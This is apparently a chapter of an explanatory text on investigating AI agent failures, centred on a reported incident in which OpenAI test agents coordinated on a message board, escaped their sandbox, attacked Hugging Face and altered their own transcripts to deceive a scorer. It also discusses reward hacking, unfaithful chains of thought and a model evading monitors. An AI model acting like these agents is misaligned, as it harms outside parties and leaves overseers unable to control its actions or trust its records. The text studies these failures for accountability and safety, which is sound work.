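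The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued that the weather was too cold for the rings to seal properly. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, later testified that he couldn't quantify his concern and knew only that the conditions were "away from goodness". NASA managers challenged the engineers' evidence, and the company's own managers eventually approved the launch. The engineers lost the argument partly because they couldn't put a number on their concern, as happened to OpenAI's testers a few decades later.

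AI developers have also had years to get used to strange behaviour. In its 2024 system card for the o1 model, a document about the model's capabilities and risks, OpenAI described a hacking test in which the target computer failed to start. The model explored the test network, found a control system that someone had left open by mistake, and used it to get the answer. OpenAI called this benign and the sort of troubleshooting it expected from models, although it also noted that the model had shown elements of power-seeking.

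That judgement was defensible, since the model had harmed nobody, but it resembles the early decisions about the booster rings. By 2026, OpenAI regarded this kind of cheating as a common problem and had fixed the vast majority of the cases it had found. Someone with that experience could easily see the June message board as one more case to fix. Without knowing the employees' reasoning, we can't tell whether anyone saw it that way.

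The theatre agent could have the same effect on a hospital. If it postpones 50 operations for doubtful reasons and all 50 patients turn out fine, staff may stop questioning its reasons. Those cases are some evidence that postponements usually do little harm, but they don't make the next doubtful reason any better.

### How predictable the intrusion looked beforehand

A list of missed warnings makes a disaster look easy to foresee, because whoever writes it already knows which warnings mattered. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in experiments published in 1975. He gave people a passage about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked them how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who weren't told the result gave a British victory an average probability of about 34%, while those told that the British had won gave it about 57%.

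The effect also appeared when Fischhoff told people an outcome that hadn't happened. People who didn't know the result gave the Gurkhas about a 21% chance of winning, but people who had been told that the Gurkhas won gave them about 38%. In further experiments, he asked people to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, but it still influenced their answers.

In another study that year, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various results of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union before he went. Afterwards, people tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to the events they believed had happened. So asking commentators whether they expected the Hugging Face incident isn't enough to establish whether they did.

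Several people called the Hugging Face incident predictable once they knew about it. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes it as "the world's most predictable thing" and criticises OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for letting it surprise him. The evidence for his surprise is a second-hand report that this was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally", but people can feel an event viscerally even when they expected it.

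Marcus (2026) writes in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* that he had been warning of exactly this for three years. But he describes the nightmare as a greedy company causing chaos while the government does nothing, a prediction that many different events could have fulfilled.

*What Makes a Warning Shot?* makes a better case by pointing to earlier public incidents. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had got out of a test environment and then posted on public web pages without being told to. The blog post was also written after the Hugging Face incident, so its author knew which precedents to choose. But those precedents were already public, and hindsight can't have changed what Anthropic published in April. Even so, fifteen state attorneys general called the Hugging Face incident "unprecedented", perhaps because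 Anthropic had put its account deep in a 244-page document.

Two OpenAI employees had emailed executives a more specific warning months earlier, that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026). The employees, who remained anonymous, said executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. OpenAI's spokesman responded that the company takes all such concerns seriously.

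The reporters saw some of the messages, which are stronger evidence than anyone's memory. The employees had predicted the weakness that let the break-in go unnoticed, though not the break-in itself. If their account is right, somebody told the executives about the risk and they gave the schedule priority, so blindness or scattered information can't entirely explain their decision.

The type of harm was therefore foreseeable before May. OpenAI had built a sandbox because an agent might try to reach the internet, and its own o1 model had already gone outside the intended limits of a hacking test. How the harm would happen was much harder to predict. None of these commentators cites an earlier forecast that agents in separate runs would set up a message board and then use previously unknown software flaws to get out together. OpenAI describes the combination of events as rare and unexpected,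 which seems fair given what people could have predicted in April.

It is much less convincing as a description of early July. By then agents had set up the message board, reached the internet and taken control of an internal service. OpenAI's logs also showed that in May agents had used other people's exposed credentials on Hugging Face's site, though OpenAI has found no evidence that those runs were connected to the later break-in. Someone with all this information could have predicted that agents would try again, and might have guessed where they would go.

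Acting on the signs might not have prevented the break-in. According to The Next Web's headline, it could have, but OpenAI admitted only that it could have responded earlier. OpenAI did respond firmly to the outage of 4 July, yet agents were back on the internet within four days. Stopping the tests on 27 June until someone understood the message board would have had a better chance of preventing the break-in. To judge fairly whether the on-call staff should have done that, we would need to know how many similar alerts they had investigated before and how many were false alarms. OpenAI's report doesn't include either number.

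## Reconstructing what happened after a failure

After OpenAI discovered that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, it had to find out why. It had an advantage over most accident investigators because the agents had written down much of their reasoning as they worked. In late July 2026, it let METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could become dangerous, study some of these records with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found.

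### Six days at OpenAI

The three investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the dates they could study, agreed on seven questions with them, and could remove non-public information from their report. METR states that the removals left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise.

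The investigators had over 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and chain of thought.

On the first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. To see how much these left out, they picked 100 messages from the board at random. Fifteen were about the attack on Hugging Face, and they could match only three of those to an author in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test with more messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

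For the third visit, OpenAI supplied a larger set of transcripts, based on a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them and identified which agents probably wrote six more. With one message in 100 unaccounted for, the 95% upper bound on the share written by agents missing from the set is about 4.7%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. This is consistent with METR's estimate that its transcripts cover the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity.

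The test could not detect an agent that communicated only through other channels, because its sample came from the main board. The investigators found other channels, but their searches suggested that these carried only a small minority of the relevant messages.

### A mistaken first explanation

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for the test. About 1,200 of them communicated on the board, and about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part.

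Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. Yet the obvious explanation for the break-in was that they wanted to steal the answers to their test. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, published shortly after the break-in, gave this as their goal, and OpenAI had said much the same.

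They held back from using this because they had read the research paper about the test, which led them to believe that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. Many had also concluded that their own task was impossible to solve in the intended way. They therefore looked for ways to fool the scorer, and hoped to find clues about it at Hugging Face.

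The agents were wrong about the scorer. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never set up that check, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had. A log of their actions would probably not have revealed this mistake, because an agent downloading a private dataset looks the same whether it wants answers or information about scoring.

The agents' motives appear more mixed than this account suggests. The investigators had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. It recorded an interest in the scorer for 97 of them and an interest in solutions or other agents' transcripts for 89, so it found both in at least 86. When asked to pick one main motive, it chose the scorer for around 60% and solutions or transcripts for roughly 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully,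 and they warn that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

OpenAI still writes, in the technical report it published on the same day, that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". That is probably true of a sizeable minority, but it seems unlikely to be true of the whole group, because the agents could already produce the answers. This matters for prevention, since a designer who thinks the agents were after the answers would try to hide the answers better, which would do little to stop agents that are mainly trying to find out how they will be scored.

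Cotra later listed five things she had been very wrong about when she started:

- **Scale.** She assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, or that one agent had started several helpers.
- **Messages.** She had read that agents were "leaving notes" for each other, and thought this might be a garbled account of something ordinary.
- **Goals.** She thought they were after the answers.
- **Cooperation.** She did not expect agents to risk failing their own tasks so that others could learn something, which several did.
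- **Records.** She had not expected agents to make such efforts to alter the records of what they had done.

Cotra studies this kind of behaviour for a living and had read OpenAI's first statement. Hindsight bias usually leads people to play down their surprise, so her list is fairly good evidence that the public account had misled careful readers. But about a week after she began work, OpenAI gave a conference talk with many more details, so outsiders would have corrected some of these errors without her.

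The transcripts also count against a more innocent explanation, that the agents thought Hugging Face was part of the test. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, agents often acknowledged that they were doing something unintended. One reasoned that the attack was out of scope but continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it." Another refused to take part. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

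### Missing and altered records

Most of the transcripts had small gaps. Some agents' computing environments had been reset, which wiped their recent activity, and some transcripts ended too early. METR thinks it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

Some agents had also altered parts of their own records. The investigators found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. Every case they found was a small and obvious test, and the agents' stated aim was to deceive the automated scorer rather than people. But more skilful alterations would have been harder to notice, so the investigators can't rule out that they missed some.

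They found these changes only on the second-to-last day. An earlier search for deception had missed them, and a report written after the second visit would not have included them.

OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. METR found altered entries in the transcripts OpenAI had given it. Both can be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use a different set of logs, but neither report addresses the discrepancy. METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication.

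### AI agents as analysts

Three people could not have read this much text. Two million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) is a low guess for the length of each transcript from these agents, and equals roughly 1.5 million words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read one transcript and about 65 working years to read all 1,300.

So the investigators delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages and made mistakes that took time to find. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR expects that other errors remain.

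Using GPT-5.6 Sol as an analyst was also awkward because the model was itself under investigation. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it, and the rest ran on an internal research model. The investigators saw no sign that their analysts lied to them, but they doubt they would have noticed any lies.

One of the agents in the attack had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-looking description. The analyst's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, since other agents on the board had approved the change.

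Repeating an analysis can't fix this kind of error. Suppose an analyst misses 30% of deceptive acts. If its misses are random, two independent readings will both miss only 9%. If it misses them because the agent's excuse misleads it, a second copy of the same model will probably miss the same 30%. A different company's model, or a person reading a random sample, would be a better check. The investigators read some passages themselves, but an analyst had picked out most of them.

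These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. Thousands of surviving messages show that agents communicated on a huge scale, regardless of how the analysts interpreted them. The figures for motives depend on how a model interpreted other models' reasoning, and the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people depends on the analysts recognising deception.

### What the investigation left open

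The investigators could not explain why a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, all stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. They suspect that some outside process shut them down. Because the agents stopped, nobody knows whether they would have succeeded in cheating. The investigators also could not explain why agents that worried so much about a scorer reading their actions seemed unconcerned about it reading their thoughts.

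Other questions were outside the agreed scope, including how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. The period in scope ended on 13 July, when Hugging Face shut the agents out. Six days later, according to OpenAI, agents gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

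Critics complained that the team was much too small and its scope much too narrow, and asked why nobody independent had examined those later events. The complaint seems fair, although OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them far more data than it had first planned. METR also discloses that it has a conflict of interest because it depends on good relations with AI companies. It considered whether its report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in future. That concern influenced some drafting decisions, though METR stands by its conclusions.

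An explanation may cover four things, and the investigation examined two of them. It dealt well with what happened and fairly well with the agents' stated reasoning. It did not examine the models' internal computation, which the stated reasoning may not reflect, or their training, for which OpenAI's own account is the main source.

### OpenAI's account of the causes

OpenAI blames a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. No model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

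$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700}\approx 47.$$

That is strong evidence that hopeless tasks drove agents to the board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part.

OpenAI then looked for the origins of the behaviour in the models' training and found that reinforcement learning had sometimes rewarded agents for breaking the rules. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and was rewarded. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the website didn't allow this. The agent gave itself extra powers over the computer, changed the time and was also rewarded. In one of the training runs behind the research model, this sort of probing became more common as training went on.

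The explanation for the message board is similar. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool. Some models learned to cooperate through improvised channels even when the tool was switched off, and training reinforced this. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level during the run that OpenAI examined, but more serious violations, such as passing on data that agents weren't supposed to share, rose sharply.

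This account is plausible and fits how reinforcement learning works. But like the explanation for the spread of goblins, it relies heavily on things that increased together during training. The models were also becoming more capable during that time, and a more capable agent might probe its surroundings more often even without being rewarded for it. OpenAI could separate these explanations by retraining a model without the faulty tasks, but its report describes no such experiment.

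OpenAI ran an experiment on the agents' instructions. When it gave models the instructions and software that its customers use, their tendency to break into infrastructure during the test could fall by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI calls some of these results preliminary. They suggest that the test's set-up contributed a great deal to the behaviour, but they don't show where the underlying tendency came from.

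### Records that an investigation needs

In July, before its investigation began, METR had published a description of what a thorough inquiry into an AI agent's misbehaviour would require. The Decoder reports that METR expected a full inquiry to take weeks or months. The investigators got only part of what METR had asked for:

| What METR asked for | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Complete transcripts | A little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board |
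| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model that about 95% of the agents used |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None |
| Experiments that remove parts of the training data | None |

Carson Ezell and co-authors had proposed a similar list in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). They recommended that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools, and give investigators access to them on request.

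Safety measures can make it harder to reconstruct a failure. After the break-in, OpenAI encrypted the research model and restricted access to it, which was sensible for a model that had just attacked another company. But this prevented the investigators from putting the model in the same situation again, changing one thing and seeing whether it behaved differently. They would have needed a preserved copy that they could run in strict isolation.

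Even simple omissions caused a lot of work. The transcripts didn't give the time of each action, so the investigators found the moments when an agent had seen a clock and assumed that the actions in between were evenly spaced. If an agent saw 10:00 and then 11:00, with 59 steps between them, the investigators placed the steps one minute apart, even if one had taken half an hour. The estimates were mostly accurate when METR tested them, but small errors can matter when working out which of two agents had an idea first.

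A hospital that uses the theatre agent could easily avoid some of these problems. It could record the time of every action and store the log where the agent can't change it. It could also keep a copy of each patient's notes as they stood when the agent read them, because by the time anyone investigates, a nurse will probably have replaced "repeat bloods pending" with the results. Keeping the exact version of the model is harder, since that usually depends on the company that supplies it.

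## Whether the reasons for a model's behaviour can be found

The METR and Redwood investigators could read the reasons OpenAI's agents wrote down for attacking Hugging Face, but they couldn't check whether those reasons caused the attack. That would have required other evidence, such as the model's internal computations or its training data.

### Reasons that models leave out

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and other researchers at Anthropic, tested the faithfulness of chains of thought, meaning how well a model's stated reasons match what produced its answer. The researchers gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. Some hints were innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. Others were more suspicious, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access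 to a system and that the correct answer was A.

If a model switched to the suggested answer when it saw the hint, the hint had probably caused the switch. The researchers corrected for switches that would have happened by chance, then checked whether the chain of thought mentioned using the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions.

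The researchers also trained a model on questions where it could earn a reward by following a hint to a wrong answer. It learned to do this on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the six versions of the experiment, its chain of thought mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. In those five, an overseer who relied on the chain of thought would almost never have discovered what the model was doing.

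But these models could follow a hint without writing anything down. Hiding the reason for an act is harder when the act requires a lot of written reasoning. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied such tasks in 2025 and found that models could hide their intentions from a monitor only with considerable help, such as detailed instructions from people. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also had to plan over many steps, which may be why they wrote so much about the attack.

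This safeguard may be getting weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September, acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. Gizmodo quotes a stronger phrase from the model's safety card, "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability".

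A model that behaves better would also write fewer incriminating things, and OpenAI found that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. But better behaviour can't explain the results of the evasion tests, because the testers knew that the model was misbehaving in them. More reassuringly, OpenAI saw no sign that Astra was hiding its reasoning in ordinary-looking text. The company therefore thinks the risk may be mostly confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

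Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a "looped" design, which runs text through the same layers of the network repeatedly so the model can do more work before it writes a word. The experts who told Fortune they were alarmed worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the idea further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

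### Tracing a cause inside the network

Interpretability researchers try to explain behaviour from a model's internal computations. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku using tools that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in a companion paper. The method works as follows:

1. A single unit in the network often responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers train a more readable substitute for part of the model. It has 30 million features, many of which respond to one recognisable concept.
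2. For a particular prompt, they calculate how much each active feature contributes to other features and to the answer. They discard the weak connections and group similar features together, which leaves a diagram of the main steps.
3. The diagram describes the substitute, so they return to the original model, suppress or strengthen the features in question, and check whether its behaviour changes as the diagram predicts.

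For example, the researchers asked the model to complete the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". In the diagram, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar question about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". A model that had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin would not have changed its answer in this way.

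The diagram also included a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model used both routes at once. Lindsey and colleagues found several parallel routes for almost every prompt they investigated. Finding and removing one cause of an act therefore might not prevent the act.

The method can also detect false reasoning. The researchers gave the model a calculation that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that someone had got 4 by hand. The model's written working gave the cosine as 0.8, which it got by dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4 or for dividing by 5, the model moved away from 0.8. They couldn't find out why the model had used the suggested answer, because their method doesn't trace how a model selects which earlier words to use.

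Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If an investigation depends on five decisions by an agent, each with an independent 25% chance of being explained, the chance of explaining at least one is $1-0.75^5\approx76\%$, but the chance of explaining all five is $0.25^5\approx0.1\%$. The real chances are probably lower, because a failed agent's transcript is far longer than these prompts and investigators can't choose a convenient one.

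Researchers now have tools that work on more recent models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper by Wes Gurnee and co-authors at Anthropic, presents a method for finding concepts that a model could put into words but hasn't. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers find the pattern of internal activity that, averaged over 1,000 prompts, makes the model more likely to produce that word now or later. They can then list the words whose patterns are strongest at each stage of the model's computation.

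When a model was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appeared in the list, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that needed an unspoken step like this, such replacements changed the answer as predicted in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

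These patterns account for at most 10% of the variation in a model's internal activity, and some behaviour doesn't depend on them. In one experiment, a model read a passage in Spanish and the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the list both times, but the pattern for it affected only the answer about authors.

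If the theatre agent postpones patients by habit, the way this model continued in Spanish, an investigator might find "unready" in its list of words and wrongly conclude that this was why it acted. Replacing the pattern and running the agent again would show that this was wrong, but wouldn't reveal the true cause.

### Tracing a cause to the training data

Even a complete account of a model's computations wouldn't show how the model learned them. The most direct way to test whether particular data caused a behaviour is to remove that data, train the model again and see whether the behaviour disappears. This is cheap for a small fine-tuning run, and the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment did something similar when they replaced insecure code with secure code. Retraining a whole model is very expensive; Sam Altman has said that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. Because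 training involves some randomness, retraining once may also not be enough to show whether the data caused the behaviour.

Suppose a model was trained on 1,000 datasets and only one of them caused a bad habit. Designers could retrain the model without half the datasets, see whether the habit disappeared, and keep halving the set of possible causes. They would find the dataset responsible in ten training runs, since $2^{10}=1{,}024$, at a total cost of about $1 billion. But if two datasets could each cause the habit on their own, removing either one alone would not stop it, and the search could easily go wrong.

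Influence estimates avoid retraining. They use calculus to predict what would happen if a single training example were missing. If $f$ is the behaviour of interest, $L$ is the model's error on the example, $n$ is the number of examples and $H$ measures how sharply the average error curves as the weights change, then removing the example changes $f$ by about

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f^{\mathsf T}H^{-1}\nabla L.$$

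The symbol $\nabla$ stands for how quickly a quantity changes as each weight changes. Suppose a model has one weight, equal to the average of its training data, and the data are nine 1s and an 11. The weight is then 2. If the error is half the squared difference between the weight and an example, $H$ is 1 and $\nabla L$ for the last example is $2-11=-9$. The formula therefore predicts, without retraining the model, that removing the 11 would lower the weight by 0.9, which is close to the true figure of 1.

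Answers from real models are much harder to trace. In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied an approximate version of this method to language models with up to 52 billion weights. They found that influence was usually spread over many passages of training text, so an answer could rarely be traced to just one. Checking every passage for every question would have taken too much computation, so one of their shortcuts was to check only passages that shared distinctive words with the model's answer. This shortcut would work badly for subliminal learning, because the number sequences contained no words about owls.

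The formula is also less reliable for estimating the effect of removing a large amount of data, because that can change the weights a lot. Its best use is probably to produce a list of training data that may have caused a behaviour. Designers can then test the items on that list by retraining a smaller model. This is practical, though the smaller model may not learn the same behaviour.

### Accuracy against understanding

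Better tools and more money would solve many of these problems, but Yampolskiy thinks they could never solve all of them. In his mortgage example, an explanation that covers all hundred facts is too long to understand, and one that covers only two is inaccurate.

But an incomplete explanation can still be true. Suppose the network adds up points for the hundred facts and approves any applicant whose total is 0 or more. One applicant scores −20, including −35 for her debts. The explanation "She would have got the loan if her debts had counted for nothing" leaves out the other 99 facts, but it is accurate, because her total would have been 15. The bank can check this by setting the points for her debts to 0 and running the network again.

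Yampolskiy's argument is stronger when the facts interact. A hundred yes-or-no facts allow $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, different applicants. If a system had decided each case by tossing a coin, nothing shorter than the full list of decisions could describe them. A real network couldn't store that list, even with a trillion weights. It can handle new applicants only because it has learned some regularities. These might still be too complicated for people to follow, and a network probably fails in the cases where its regularities are strangest.

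Yampolskiy considers whether an AI could make only decisions it can explain, but objects that it would then sometimes have to pass over the best one. That is a real drawback, but a hospital might accept using its operating theatres slightly less in return for a surgical schedule its staff could understand.

He also appeals to Gödel's theorem that some true mathematical statements have no proof. If explanations are like proofs, he argues, then some decisions have no explanation. But he confuses why a system made a decision with whether the decision was right. Whenever a program finishes running, the record of its steps is a proof that it would produce that output, though the record may be far too long to read.

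Chess is a better example for Yampolskiy than the mortgage or the theorem. Computers have worked out perfect play for positions with up to seven pieces, and in some of these one side can force checkmate but needs more than 500 moves. Anyone with the software can check that each move is correct. Yet the chess writer Tim Krabbé, after playing through a shorter win of this type, wrote that a grandmaster would understand the moves no better than someone who had learned the game the day before. An understandable account may still exist. The grandmaster John Nunn studied computer tables for simpler endings and found general principles that people could learn.

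In 2009 the philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process opaque to someone who doesn't know all its relevant steps, and essentially opaque to someone who never could, given the limits of their mind. Reading a trillion weights at one per second would take about 32,000 years, so if every weight is relevant, a large model is essentially opaque to everybody. But which steps are relevant depends on the question. To explain why the model answered "Sacramento", the researchers needed to know that they had replaced Texas with California, not what every weight was doing.

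### Too many explanations

Even when researchers find a short and accurate account of a model's behaviour, there may be others that contradict it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One of several ways to do this is to check that at least one input is 1 but not both. Another is to check whether only the first is 1 or only the second is.

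The network had two hidden layers of three units each, which was small enough to search thoroughly. The researchers found 85 different parts of it that could each compute XOR perfectly without the rest. These parts had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each as a series of logical steps, for a total of 45,543 explanations. As the researchers increased the size of the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, although training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number.

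A part that can do the job alone isn't necessarily the part that does it in the intact network, just as either engine might be able to drive a ship that normally uses both. But the researchers also tried a more demanding test. They took two candidate methods for computing XOR and altered the network's internal activity to see whether the output changed as it would if the network were using each method. Both methods passed perfectly, in a total of 159 places.

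Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are drastically different from large language models, which may not have this problem to the same degree. They argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at larger scales should demonstrate that. They also discuss whether it matters, since an explanation might be good enough if it lets people predict and control what the network does.

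In an investigation, the difference between two explanations matters if they imply different repairs. Suppose one explanation of the theatre agent's behaviour is that it postpones anyone whose notes mention a pending test, and another is that it postpones anyone whose operation could make room for two shorter ones. Both explanations fit the bowel patient's case. The hospital can tell them apart by giving the agent an invented patient who has a pending test but whose operation is already short. If two explanations imply the same effect for every change the hospital could make, it can repair the agent without choosing between them.

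So these results make it harder to identify the one true explanation, but they don't support the claim that behaviour is unexplainable, since the XOR network has thousands of explanations that people can understand.

### How well people explain themselves

John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics often hold AI to a higher standard than people. When a judge or doctor explains a decision, we accept reasons such as "the patient was not ready" and don't ask which neurons fired. Zerilli and colleagues think a similar level of explanation should usually be enough for a machine. Yampolskiy agrees that people are black boxes, and mentions experiments in which people made up reasons for what they had already done, but he takes this as a sign that every sufficiently complex mind has the same limitation.

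A 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describes an experiment much like the one with hints. Shoppers compared four pairs of stockings laid out in a row and chose the one they thought was best. The pairs were identical, but 40% of people chose the one on the far right and only 12% chose the one on the far left. No shopper mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested that it could have affected their choice, nearly all denied it.

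A model's false reasons can do harm even though people give false reasons too. We have a lifetime's experience of where other people's explanations tend to go wrong, and much less experience with models. A model's odd habit can also affect every hospital that uses it, while a surgeon's affects only her own patients. However, investigators can run a model a thousand times on the same notes with one word changed, which they can't do with a surgeon.

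People also prevent many harms without fully explaining them. James Lind's trial in 1747 showed that citrus fruit cured scurvy, and the British navy largely got rid of the disease with lemon juice long before anyone discovered vitamin C. Similarly, OpenAI could remove the reward that encouraged goblins without knowing which internal computations produced them.

But a fix based on a partial explanation can stop working when circumstances change. In the 1860s the navy switched from lemons to West Indian limes, which seemed just as good because people thought the acid prevented scurvy. The limes contained much less vitamin C, and scurvy returned on an Arctic expedition in 1875. Similarly, if a hospital forbids its agent to postpone patients over pending tests, but the tests were never the real reason for the postponements, the fix may fail with the next version of the model.

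### Models that people can read from the start

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that for important decisions people should stop trying to explain black-box models and build interpretable ones instead. In a 2019 paper, she pointed out that if a simple explanation matches a complicated model in 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and that if it matched in every case, nobody would need the complicated model.

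One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It can draw on more than a hundred pieces of information, and its formula is secret. Rudin and her colleagues produced a model that predicts a new arrest within two years if the person:

- is a man aged 18 to 20,
- is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, or
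- has more than three previous offences.

The model was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Florida. A defendant can see exactly why it made its prediction, including that it counts his age and sex against him, which he may reasonably think is unfair.

Rudin argues that when many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple, so people don't usually have to give up accuracy to get a readable model. This multiplicity complicates attempts to explain an existing network, but it helps someone choosing which model to build.

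Her case is strongest for data that fit in a table, such as ages and previous offences. Nobody has built a readable model that can hold a conversation or write software as well as the leading language models. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained small language models in which nearly all the weights were zero. This made some simple skills much easier to trace, but such models need far more computing power to match the ability of ordinary ones.

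A system can also be partly readable. The hospital could use a language model only to extract facts from the notes, such as "blood test pending, result not needed before surgery", and then order the list with a points system that fits on one page. The language model might still misread a note for reasons nobody can find. But a doctor could see the misreading, and the points system couldn't develop a hidden bias towards routine cases.

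### Unexplained or unexplainable

To show that a failure is unexplainable, someone would have to identify a particular failure and explain why no account of it could be both accurate and understandable. Nobody has done this. The low success rates of interpretability methods are evidence about the tools researchers had in 2025 and 2026.

Some failures may still have no understandable explanation. The 500-move checkmates suggest that this may be true of some correct decisions, and it could also be true of some harmful ones. If good researchers with full access to a model searched for years for the cause of a failure and found nothing, that would be some evidence that the failure was unexplainable, though it would be hard to rule out bad luck or poor tools.

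The distinction will make little practical difference to many overseers. A hospital has to decide within days whether to keep using an agent that has injured a patient. If researchers need three years to find the cause, and the developer replaces the model after six months, the explanation will come too late for that decision, even if it is accurate and everyone can understand it.

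## Whether unforeseeability excuses developers in law

Suppose the woman whose bowel operation the theatre agent postponed sues the agent's developer. She can do this even if nobody ever works out why the agent postponed the operation. If she claims negligence, the developer will probably argue that nobody could have foreseen what happened. Whether this defence works depends a lot on how specifically the court describes the harm.

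### Where foreseeability comes in

Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. Courts ask what a defendant could have foreseen because people can't take precautions against a danger they have no reason to expect. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article about AI agents and American negligence law, explains that the question can come up at three stages:

| Stage | What the court asks | Who usually decides |
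|---|---|---|
| **Duty** | Did the developer have to take care to protect people like this patient? | A judge |
| **Breach** | Did it take less care than a reasonable developer would, given the risks it should have foreseen? | A jury |
| **Proximate cause** | Is the injury closely enough connected to those risks? | A jury |

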